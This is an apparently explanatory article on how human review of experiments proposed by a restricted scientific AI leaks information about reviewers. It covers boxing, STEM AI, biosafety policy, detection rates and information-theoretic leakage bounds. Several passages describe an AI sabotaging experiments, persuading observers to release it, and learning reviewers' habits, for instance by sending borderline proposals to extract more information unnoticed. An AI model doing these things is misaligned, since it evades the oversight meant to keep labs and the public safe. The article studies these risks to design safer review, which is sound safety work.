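# Human oversight of experiments and information leakage to a restricted AI

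## The conflict between reviewing experiments and keeping an AI ignorant of people

A restricted AI works only on scientific or technical problems, and its developers keep it, as far as they can, from learning about people. Some writers on AI safety have proposed building such systems, reasoning that a machine that knows little about how people think would struggle to deceive or manipulate them. No developer has built one at the frontier of AI capability, so most claims about them rest on argument and on analogies with other systems.

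Keeping an AI ignorant of people becomes harder once it starts designing experiments. A proposed experiment might make something dangerous, by accident or because the AI is working against the people who rely on it, so someone should review the proposal before a laboratory carries it out. But the reviewer also approves or rejects the proposal, and the AI can usually tell which.

In a hypothetical case, a restricted AI is looking for an enzyme that digests a common plastic. It proposes forty variants of a known protein, and a biologist reviews the list before the laboratory makes any of them. The biologist rejects only the seventeenth, because a stretch of it resembles part of a toxin. A week later, the AI receives the other thirty-nine results. It now knows more about enzymes, but it also has a strong hint about the biologist, because the missing result suggests that somebody stopped variant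 seventeen. A failed synthesis could explain one missing result, but it would less easily explain five if all five variants contained the same toxin-like stretch. By then, the AI could predict fairly well what this biologist will allow.

That ability to predict is a small human model. A human model is anything an AI has learned that lets it predict how people think, judge or behave. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. A biologist's file of passed and refused proposals is very nearly the training data for such a model.

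### Where people enter the loop

An AI that does laboratory science goes round the same five steps again and again, and people can turn up at any of them.

1. The AI proposes an experiment, for example a set of protein sequences to make and a measurement to take. No person needs to be present, though a person chose the problem.
2. A reviewer checks the proposal for hazard and for sabotage, which is an AI's deliberate use of experiments to mislead or harm the people who rely on them. The reviewer passes the proposal, refuses it or asks for changes.
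3. Technicians or robots run whatever the reviewer passed. Technicians also swap reagents, make slips and go home at weekends.
4. Somebody, or a program, turns the instrument readings into a record and sends it to the AI. A reviewer may look again at this point and hold a result back.
5. The AI learns from the record, either by keeping it at hand while it works or because its developers retrain it on the new data. Then it proposes again.

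Leakage here means information about people reaching the restricted AI, rather than secrets getting out. Some of it comes from routine laboratory work. If results never arrive on a Sunday, for example, their timing reveals something about the working week. A laboratory can deal with this by using robots and sending every record in the same format at the same hour.

It is much harder to stop review from leaking information about people. Its purpose is to let human judgement change what happens next, and the AI learns from what happens next. A review that stops an experiment therefore leaks information unless somebody hides the refusals or shuts the system down the first time one occurs. Saying nothing to the AI leaks less than a written explanation would, but the missing result still reveals the refusal.

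### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) outlines a restricted AI called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, methods for inspecting a model's internal computations, to make sure those computations involve nothing outside these subjects.

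Hubinger hopes for a system that can solve hard technical problems but is much less able to trick people than one with a detailed picture of human behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good psychological model makes it much easier for a system to break into secured systems, hide its activity and manipulate people, because it can work out what mistakes people are likely to make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its actions. They also think that only a small change in design separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them, so a mundane programming error could have worse results than it would in a system that knew only chemistry. They add that people can audit a system's work more independently when the system has not modelled its auditors. Neither work tests these arguments by experiment.

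Hubinger does not regard the recipe as safe on its own. At the limit of performance, a STEM AI would probably be malign, because some subgoals, such as gathering resources, serve almost any aim and can set a system against people. The hope is that a model that considers only its technical problems never reaches the point of working against people. But a model that thinks only about science could still build a second model that thinks about other things.

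Hubinger sees two ways to deal with this. Developers could try to prevent the trained model from running any internal search towards a goal, or they could ensure that any such search is myopic, so that the model picks each output by a fixed standard without considering the output's later consequences. Hubinger suggests that leaving people out of the training might make either task easier, since modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become agent-like itself. The recipe still relies heavily on its transparency tools, and in discussing a different proposal Hubinger doubts that such tools would catch a model that was actively trying to fool them.

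Hubinger thinks that using a STEM AI on purely technical problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could lead to cures for major illnesses. But a STEM AI could not help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, because that work requires thinking about people. It is the only one of the eleven proposals with this gap. Hubinger worries that it could give people powerful technology for building further AI systems without improving their understanding of how to make those systems safe.

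Hubinger's description doesn't cover who would approve an experiment. For abstract problems, nobody has to, because a program can check a proof. But to develop a cure, somebody has to make the molecule in a laboratory and test it on living cells. So the conflict between reviewing experiments and keeping the AI ignorant of people arises in the work that would make a STEM AI worth building.

A narrow syllabus can reduce what an AI learns about people but not eliminate it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem independent of human concerns leak a little about their origins. For example, a puzzle contains information about whoever set it, and it is hard to specify a transit system for a new city without describing its riders. Current mathematics training data also reveals something about people. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) lists textbooks, lecture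 notes and solutions to problem sets among the training data, and people write textbooks with confused students in mind. For experiment review, the question is how much more the AI would learn from a steady stream of human decisions.

Another way to make a scientific AI safer is to remove its goals instead of its knowledge of people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" designed this way. It would build causal theories to explain data and compute the probabilities of answers to questions, without acting to bring about any state of the world it preferred. Such a system could know a biologist's habits thoroughly and have no goal that this knowledge would serve. However, the paper treats agency as a matter of degree and allows that it could return through deliberate modification or unplanned behaviour, so there is still some reason to keep the AI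 ignorant of people as a second barrier.

### Boxes, oracles and information leaking in

AI boxing is the older idea of confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel that people watch. An oracle AI is one kind of boxed AI. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An AI that proposes experiments is close to an oracle that is repeatedly asked what to try next, except that a laboratory then acts on each answer and sends back the results.

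Early in the boxing debate, the philosopher David Chalmers gave a reason in *The Singularity* (2010) to guard what enters the box as well as what leaves it. Chalmers was concerned with machines that match human intelligence and then surpass it, possibly by a great deal, and suggested that developers first create them in virtual worlds, where they could act freely without affecting ours. Ideally, such a world would be "leakproof", so that nothing could get out. Chalmers then argued that this ideal is self-defeating.

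A virtual world is useful or interesting to people only if the systems inside it affect them in some way, so people must at least be able to watch it. Watching lets information out of the virtual world, and that information affects the people who see it. The world's creators will presumably keep some way to give the systems more access, such as to the internet. Information that influences the observers can therefore lead to the systems being given that access.

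A system able to talk could try to persuade its observers to release it by describing the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. If it had some understanding of human psychology, it would have many more ways to persuade them, and a system far beyond human intelligence could work out which messages were likely to succeed. Even without conversation, a system that had read human texts could use them to model its observers, then behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Chalmers therefore concludes that preventing systems from escaping requires preventing information from leaking in. The resulting advice is to avoid communicating with the systems, give them no access to information about people, and remove any design quirks from which they could infer something about their designers.

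The steps of this argument are not equally certain. It is close to a truism that observation lets information out. The claim that a vastly superhuman system would almost certainly escape if it wanted to is a conjecture, for which Chalmers points only to some role-playing experiments in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. For a restricted AI in a laboratory, the argument needs only the milder premise that knowing more about a reviewer makes it easier to get something past them. Few would dispute this, but how much easier is an open question. Chalmers grants that a perfectly leakproof world is unattainable, but still thinks the attempt is worthwhile for early, less capable systems. His closing maxims include "Minimize input".

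Chalmers had given a version of the argument at a conference in New York the year before. According to Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, he required that people be able to see into the simulation but that the intelligences inside be unable to discern how people react. This at least makes sense for a virtual world, because it runs on its own physics and observers can watch for as long as they like without responding. But gwern, a commenter on Wood's post, objected that any simulation rich enough to grow an AI would need constant data input and intervention from outside.

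Laboratory science needs that input because the proteins are outside the box. Every result has to cross into the box, and the reviewer's decision crosses with it. Each decision also has different stakes from the one large choice Chalmers imagined, whether to open the box, because a reviewer makes small choices all day. Each approval lets the AI do one more thing to the physical world.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) recast Chalmers's ideal as the "AI confinement problem", a name that echoes a problem Butler Lampson posed for ordinary computer programs in 1973. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment, but claimed only that it might delay the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefits.

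### Today's models and three designs for a restricted one

Current frontier models are very far from this ideal. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including general web content, and more than a million hours of audio, some of it conversation. OpenAI also used people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, where their settings allowed it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* likewise lists web documents and recorded speech. These general models already do laboratory work alongside people. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its protein design experts had used one, Mythos 5, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Hiding a biologist's refusals from such a model would protect little, because its training data already contains so much about biologists, though the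 refusals might still reveal a particular reviewer's habits.

Models trained only on abstract material exist at a much smaller scale. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes a model with 3.08 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that was trained only on synthetic mathematics and has no abilities outside that domain. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* describes a hypothetical future system that would learn only from the axioms and inference rules of set theory. Neither is close to designing a biology experiment. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether a system will model people, and either do it very well or not at all. If they choose not to, they still have to decide how anyone will check the system's experiments, and there are three designs for this.

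A human gatekeeper reviews the AI's proposals and decides which go ahead, and the AI sees those decisions. A blinded intermediary is a person or program between the reviewer and the AI that keeps the AI from seeing the reviewer's reactions. In a fully automated laboratory, machines screen, run and report experiments without a person involved in each one.

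## What human review of experiments can catch

The choice between these designs depends partly on how many dangerous experiments human reviewers catch. If they stop nearly all of them, human review may be worth using even though it lets the AI learn something about the reviewers. A laboratory would lose little by automating the review if human reviewers stop only a few.

Variant seventeen, the enzyme with the toxin-like stretch, could have got onto the biologist's list in several ways. Somebody with access to the AI may have steered it towards toxins. The AI may have added the stretch to make the enzyme more stable, without accounting for its other effects. Or the AI may be working against the laboratory and have added it deliberately. The biologist sees the same sequence in every case and can refuse it without knowing which explanation is right. But the explanation affects whether the laboratory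 should then question a colleague, correct the AI or switch it off.

### Misuse, mistakes and sabotage

When a person misuses the AI to get something harmful made, much of the useful evidence is about who wants the experiment, what they say it is for, and whether that purpose requires this organism and these materials. UKRI is Britain's main public research funder, and its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* requires reviewers to consider whether the work is justified and whether the applicants have thought properly about alternatives. But a protocol doesn't show intent. A study of how a virus escapes a vaccine could help somebody improve the vaccine or defeat it. A person could also split a project into many requests, none of them alarming by itself.

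Withholding information about people from the AI does not prevent misuse and may make it slightly harder to detect. A general-purpose model might detect inconsistencies in a user's story, but a restricted AI has little basis for identifying suspicious users, so the reviewers have to do it.

Review is better at catching mistakes, because nobody is hiding anything. The proposal lists what the AI plans to make, and a reviewer can check the organism, the materials and the planned containment against what biologists already know to be dangerous. Review can still miss hazards that biologists don't know about. A new protein may have an effect that nobody could have predicted from its sequence, so the hazard first shows up in the results. UKRI tells scientists to consider seeking fresh approval when an experiment gives an organism new properties, especially if these are unexpected and increase the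 risk. An AI that mostly proposes new designs would probably encounter unforeseen hazards more often than a scientist who makes small changes to published work.

Sabotage is harder to catch. The reviewer examines the same materials and organisms as before, but an AI that wants the laboratory to make something dangerous may have picked the proposal because it looks innocent. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory-AI venture LabOS, argued in the biotechnology magazine GEN that a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice to get a virus made and released. If a laboratory routinely makes whatever its reviewer approves, a reviewer who misses something could be that accomplice without knowing it.

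Some sabotage involves no hazardous material. An AI could propose experiments that lead the laboratory to a false conclusion or waste a year on a dead end, and a toxicologist would rightly find none of them unsafe. To catch this, a reviewer has to ask whether the protocol fits its stated aim. If the AI proposes testing forty variants of an enzyme, for example, the reviewer would ask whether the measurement can distinguish a good enzyme from a bad one, and why the AI chose those variants over more obvious ones.

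A poor answer proves little, because honest scientists often propose weak experiments. A pattern across many proposals is more likely to provide evidence. For example, the AI's proposals might usually be sound but turn weak whenever a sound experiment would test an earlier claim the AI got wrong. A reviewer might notice this by reading fifty proposals together with their results, but could not notice it from a single proposal.

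### How institutions vet experiments now

In the United States, institutional biosafety committees do much of this review. Universities and other research institutions set up these committees to approve their own scientists' experiments with engineered genetic material and to decide how strict the containment must be. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, requires the institutions it supports to have them.

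In August, NIH (2026) published a comparison of its current rules with a proposed replacement. The new policy would also cover natural disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions. It would let one or a few committee members approve some kinds of lower-risk work for the whole committee, which the current rules forbid. One person could then probably approve all forty plastic-digesting enzymes if the bacteria producing them were in the lowest of the four risk groups. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the current rules will apply until at least spring 2027.

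Stricter rules cover the most dangerous work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The policy defines this as research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

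Under this policy, the scientist in charge must first state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the institution assesses the risks and benefits with the scientist. A national review body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. Scientists whose funded work may have come to meet the definition must stop the work at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

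The government gave agencies until 18 October to set up the national body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their panels. Projects that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, according to its late-July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Reviewers will need to use a lot of judgement, because the policy moves away from lists and defines dangerous research by its risks. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome they would consider possible but highly unlikely does not count. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules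 On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

A restricted AI could do much of its work outside these rules. They do not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or individual of concern, so they would generally apply only once somebody planned to build what the AI had designed. A company that ran its own laboratory without federal money would be encouraged but not required to follow the policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a similar gap in the screening of DNA orders.

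British safety law requires laboratories that work with certain pathogens to notify the Health and Safety Executive, assess the risks and use suitable containment, whoever funds the work. UKRI sets further conditions for projects it funds, and encourages scientists to seek independent advice, for example through a local safety committee. It also promises that declaring a misuse risk won't count against an application, which gives applicants less reason to hide one. Its examples of misuse risk, in a version updated in June 2026, include "AI-driven experimental design without human intervention" in research on pathogens or toxins. A fully automated laboratory doing such research would therefore attract extra scrutiny for its lack of human involvement.

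Britain may pass more laws in this area. The Starmer government, which has since left office, planned in its July 2026 progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) to consider options for legislation on the risks of AI-enabled biology. By August, ministers were considering amending existing law to introduce gene synthesis screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The progress report also warned that attackers could corrupt biological datasets or tamper with automated laboratory equipment. In either case, a reviewer could approve a sound plan and then receive a false result.

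The American and British systems are both designed for human scientists, who sign statements and have careers to lose. A five-year funding ban would not deter an AI, so the people running it would have to sign on its behalf, for proposals they may not fully understand. The high-risk reviews also cover whole projects, with checks about once a year, whereas a restricted AI would need a decision on every batch. If each batch of enzymes took 90 days to review, the project would get through about four a year.

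GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, addresses this faster kind of laboratory in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*. It expects AI to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. It argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents, which happen more often but usually do less harm.

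GovAI makes four priority proposals. Developers of AI models with high-risk biological abilities would require biosafety certification or assurances from users before giving them access. A central registry would record accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, investors and grant-makers would take biosafety standards into account. There would also be physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where an AI chooses experiments and robots run them. These standards would include "stop conditions" under which the experiments halt until somebody has reviewed them.

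Stop conditions could catch mistakes that proposals don't reveal. For example, a laboratory might halt an experiment when a microbe survives a drug that should have killed it. The American policy already includes a similar instruction for human scientists to stop work that may have become dangerous. Cong suggests a broader condition for AI systems in laboratories: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Neither kind of condition would help much against misleading experiments, because an AI could follow a badly chosen protocol exactly.

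### How accurate reviewers are

The detection rate is the share of hazardous or sabotaged proposals that a check stops. Neither the American high-risk policy nor UKRI's statement sets a rate for reviewers to reach. A laboratory could measure its reviewers' rate directly by planting known hazards among ordinary proposals and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Researchers have run comparable tests on other kinds of checking, but the results are only a rough guide to biosafety review.

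In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Reviewers of the first paper reported an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, and a short training course made little difference to later reviews. The errors were faults of method, so finding them is more like looking for misleading experiments than looking for toxins. Reviewers may have noticed somewhat more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list a third.

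Reviewers also disagree. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. The applications were all fairly strong, which makes agreement harder. Hazard should also be easier to agree on than scientific merit, at least when an organism is on an official list. A definition that relies on "non-trivial likelihood" leaves more to reviewers' judgment.

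Rare hazards are also hard to catch because people get worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A biologist with an afternoon to read a protocol is in a better position than someone glancing at a screen, but may go months without seeing a real hazard.

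Tiredness and boredom have a similar effect. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that.

A laboratory could give its reviewers software that flags suspicious proposals, but they might come to rely on it too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In experiment review, the dangerous error is marking a hazardous proposal as safe, and a reviewer who trusted the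 software would do little to catch it. Cong also worries that people may be "overly trusting of AI", though this is an opinion rather than a measurement.

Even reviewers who spot a problem may not stop the experiment. A Shanghai inquiry reported in November 2026 on a gene-editing study in which a child died. According to City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study*, a hospital ethics committee asked for more materials, then approved the study without receiving them. A primate safety report was finished the month after the approval and the month before the child's injection, but the research team did not promptly pass its findings to the doctor leading the clinical study.

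This was one failure by a committee that reviews research on patients, so we can't infer an error rate for biosafety committees from it. But it shows how heavily reviewers depend on what the proposer chooses to send them. In a laboratory organized around a restricted AI, much of the safety evidence might come from the AI.

### The expected number of missed hazards

A simple formula shows how the detection rate matters. Suppose an AI makes N proposals, a share h of them is hazardous, and reviewers have a detection rate d. There are then N × h hazardous proposals, and each has a chance of 1 − d of getting through. The expected number of missed hazards is

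N × h × (1 − d).

If an AI makes 10,000 proposals and one in a thousand is hazardous, reviewers who stop 90% of the ten hazards will miss one on average. The chance of missing at least one is about 63%, assuming each proposal independently carries the same small risk. If the AI makes 100,000 proposals, the same reviewers would miss ten hazards on average, and they would have to stop 99% to miss only one. Reading ten times as many proposals might well make them less accurate.

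A single value of d can conceal large differences in how often reviewers catch different kinds of hazard. Suppose that nine of the original ten hazards are mistakes, of which reviewers stop 95%, and the tenth is sabotage, which they have a 20% chance of stopping. On average, they would miss 0.45 mistakes and 0.8 acts of sabotage. The overall detection rate would be 87.5%, yet nearly two-thirds of the expected misses would be sabotage. The rate could also fall over time if the AI learned what its reviewers tend to pass. The formula counts every miss equally, whether it ruins a batch of enzymes or starts an outbreak, so a laboratory would want separate figures for the worst outcomes.

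A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently stops 70% of hazards and either can refuse a proposal, together they stop 91%. Two biologists with the same training will probably overlook some of the same things, so the gain would be smaller.

A laboratory can't calculate d from its refusals alone, because it doesn't know what it missed. Random audits help a little. The American policy lets the national review body audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared no dangerous research. If two of those statements were wrong, an audit of a quarter of them would include neither about 56% of the time. Auditors would also find only the errors they could recognise, so planted hazards would be a better test.

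Reviewers could raise d by refusing anything doubtful, but they would then refuse more harmless work. In the example with 10,000 proposals, reviewers who stop nine of the ten hazards and refuse 2% of the harmless proposals would refuse about 209 in total, about 200 of them harmless. An AI that saw those refusals would mostly learn how cautious its reviewers are.

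## What an AI can learn from being reviewed

Suppose the enzyme project runs for a year, and the biologist reviews 1,000 proposals and refuses 50. The AI sees every decision. Depending on how the laboratory works, it may also see the biologist's written reasons, the biologist's changes to protocols, and how long each decision took. It may notice when another biologist takes over, and which results never arrive. All of these can leak information about people, but some leak far more than others.

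### How much a yes or no can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer that the AI could almost have guessed carries less than a bit, and a surprising one carries more. If the biologist refuses a share p of proposals, and the AI knows nothing else that would help it guess, the average decision carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

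bits. This quantity is the binary entropy, and N decisions carry at most N × H(p) bits.

When the biologist refuses 5% of proposals, a refusal carries about 4.3 bits of information and an approval about 0.07, for an average of 0.286 bits per decision. A thousand decisions therefore carry at most 286 bits, about three-quarters of them from the 50 refusals. That is enough for about 36 characters of plain text, roughly the length of a street address.

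The real figure would usually be lower, because one decision often makes the next one predictable. A biologist who has refused one enzyme for its toxin-like stretch will probably refuse the next four that contain it, so the AI learns little from those four decisions.

However, the AI chooses what to propose, so it can raise the limit. Binary entropy is highest when p is one half, where each decision carries a full bit. An AI that sent only borderline proposals could learn up to 1,000 bits from 1,000 decisions, but half its proposals would be refused, and somebody would notice. If it made only one proposal in ten borderline, the limit would rise from 286 bits to about 358, and refusals would rise from 50 to about 95, which a laboratory might attribute to a year of weaker proposals.

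### Which of the bits are about people

A refusal can also contain information about biology. If the AI didn't know that a certain stretch of protein was toxic, a refusal might help it find out, and that would be no reason for concern. The part that matters is what the decisions reveal about people to an AI that already knows the science. Information theorists would write it as a conditional mutual information:

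I(D; R | S) = H(D | S) − H(D | S, R)

Here D is the list of decisions, R is the reviewer's habits and judgement, and S is the science the AI already knows. The leakage is the first term on the right minus the second. The first term measures how uncertain the decisions are to an AI that knows the science. The second measures how uncertain they would remain if the AI also knew the reviewer thoroughly. This remaining uncertainty comes from slips, moods and biological facts the AI lacks.

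Suppose that 40 of the 50 refusals were for sequences on a published list of toxins, and that the AI has the list. It could have predicted those 40, so it learns nothing about this biologist from them. The other 960 decisions include ten refusals and carry at most about 80 bits of information. Some of that information will reflect chance, as the disagreements among NIH's grant reviewers suggest.

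Nobody can calculate this leakage exactly for a real laboratory, because that would require a complete description of both the reviewer and the AI's scientific knowledge. The upper limits are still useful for comparing channels. But Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information gets through need not limit the damage it can do, so even a small leak can do large harm.

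### Written reasons and edited protocols

If the biologist explains each of the 50 refusals in 300 characters, the AI receives 15,000 characters of English. A common rough estimate is that English contains one bit of information per character, so the explanations would contain about 15,000 bits, more than fifty times as many as the decisions.

The figure comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had people read a passage and guess the next letter. With 26 letters and a space, each character could carry about 4.8 bits, but readers guess so well that each carries only about one bit, as Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites another guessing experiment that put English at about 1.22 bits per character, which would raise the total to 18,300 bits.

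The total could also be lower. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that language models keep getting better at predicting a text as they see more of it, up to about 10,000 characters. A biologist's fiftieth explanation would probably resemble the first few, so it would carry less information. But all these estimates assume a reader fluent in English. A restricted AI that knew very little English would find the text harder to predict and receive more bits from it, though many of those bits would be about spelling and grammar.

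When a reviewer gives a written reason for refusing an experiment, much of what the AI learns is about the science, as it is with a bare refusal. For example, "This region resembles the active site of ricin" is mostly toxicology. But people rarely write only what is necessary. A reviewer might mention an accident at a previous laboratory, complain about a deadline or admit to being unsure. Even a dry note shows something of the reviewer's writing style.

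Recent experiments give some idea of how much a language model can learn from text like this. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent profiles of 33 scientists, drawn from interviews about their research. Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. The agent searched the web and named 11 of the scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not confirm every match. For the other 22, the agent gave no name or refused the task.

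They also tested how the amount of text affects the matching, using people who discussed films in more than one Reddit forum. The system had to match a person's posts in one forum to the same person's posts elsewhere, from a list of 9,781 candidates. With its threshold set so that 90% of its guesses were right, it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

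A restricted AI would be worse at naming people than the systems in these experiments, which had web search or a list of candidates and used models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. An AI without any of that might read a remark about a previous laboratory and have nothing to connect it to.

Recognising the same reviewer would be easier, because the AI would need only its own file of past comments. In another experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the system matched Reddit users' older comments to comments they had written at least a year later. It identified about a third of the users from 10,000 candidates, and 99% of the matches it made were correct. Those users had often written hundreds of comments, many more than our biologist, but a laboratory might have only five reviewers to tell apart.

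An edit is more informative than a refusal because it also shows what the reviewer would have preferred. In a protein 300 amino acids long, each amino acid can be changed to any of 19 others, which gives 5,700 possible single changes. If the biologist were equally likely to make any of them, the choice would carry about 12.5 bits, against 4.3 for a refusal. In practice, a biologist would consider only a handful of sensible changes, and the AI could guess some of them from the chemistry. The remaining information would reflect personal preference, such as a favourite reagent or a fondness for round numbers.

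Some software for choosing experiments already learns from people in this way. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a loop in which a program proposes several experiments, and an expert either picks one or rejects them all and suggests another. The program then updates its model of the science with the result. Some versions also model the expert's preferences or beliefs, because an expert's hunches can reduce the number of experiments needed. Adding this feature to a restricted AI would mean deliberately building a model of a human into it.

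### Timing and changes of reviewer

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological model in which a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of them. Let r be how strongly the person prefers the first option. With the threshold set to 1, the chance of choosing that option is 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)), and the average time taken is tanh(r) / r, where tanh(r) levels off at 1 as r grows.

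Suppose one person has a preference of strength 2 and another a preference of strength 4. The first chooses the favoured option 98.2% of the time and the second 99.97% of the time, so an observer who saw only their choices might need a couple of hundred choices to tell the two people apart. But the second person takes about half as long to decide on average, so an observer who also timed the decisions might need only ten or twenty.

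Timing would matter most for approvals, which carry very little information by themselves. An approval after two minutes suggests the biologist saw nothing to worry about, while an approval after three days suggests the proposal was nearly refused. An AI that could see the delays would learn the biologist's limits without having to cross them.

Review times are a much noisier signal than this model assumes, because a biologist reading a protocol also stops for lunch and answers emails, and some people are slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups, such as one person's decisions. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched the standard one with 61–83% of the data. The gain would probably be smaller for an AI that could not tell which reviewer had made which decision.

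A laboratory could remove most of this information by releasing decisions at a fixed hour, as it might with results. Otherwise the timing would also help the AI identify its reviewers. If one biologist works from Monday to Wednesday and another on Thursday and Friday, the AI could tell from the date of a decision which of them made it.

An AI may also be able to identify reviewers by how strict they are. If one reviewer refuses 2% of proposals and another refuses 8%, an AI that saw a hundred decisions by one of them could guess which reviewer made them correctly more than nine times in ten. Knowing who made each decision would then help it distinguish rules from reviewers' own judgment. If all five reviewers refuse a certain kind of experiment, they are probably following a rule, but if only one does, the refusal more likely reflects that reviewer's judgment.

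### Refusals an AI could have predicted

A laboratory might send the AI only the results of the experiments it ran, without any decisions. As with variant seventeen, gaps in the results would still point to the refusals.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in databases. Suppose a database holds private numbers, and people may ask for totals and maximums but must not learn any individual number. A program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one. The obvious way for it to decide is to work out the true answer and check whether that would reveal an individual number.

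Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example where refusing to answer reveals the protected data. Somebody asks for the sum of three numbers and is told it is 15, then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, the auditor could safely have said so, because nobody could tell which number it was. The answer would reveal an individual number only if the largest were 5, since all three would then have to be 5. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

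A refusal can also combine with a later answer to reveal protected numbers. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two, which reveals that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third as 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

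*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005; later version titled *Denials leak information*, 2013) proposed a condition that prevents this. An auditor is simulatable if somebody who had seen only the questions and the earlier answers could work out whether it would refuse the next question. The auditor must decide without looking at the hidden numbers. A refusal then leaks nothing about them, because the person asking could have predicted it.

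In the example with the sum of 15, a simulatable auditor would always refuse to give the largest number, since for all the asker knows it could be 5. It would refuse even when the largest was 7 and the answer would have been harmless. To leak nothing, the auditor has to refuse some safe questions.

The same reasoning applies to experiments, with the reviewer's judgement in place of the hidden numbers. If an AI could work out from the science and the published rules that the biologist would refuse a proposal, it learns nothing about the biologist from the refusal. The 40 refusals based on the toxin list were predictable in this way, and publishing more of the rules would make more refusals predictable. Approvals have to be predictable too, or the AI could learn from what the biologist approves.

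But a review that was entirely predictable would not need a biologist, because a program could apply the rules. It could still stop sabotage, since an AI that knew a rule would be unable to get a forbidden experiment past it. But it would lose the biologist's ability to notice a danger that no rule covers, which the new American policy on high-risk research relies on heavily. Refusals based on expert judgement are the hardest to predict, so the AI can learn the most from them.

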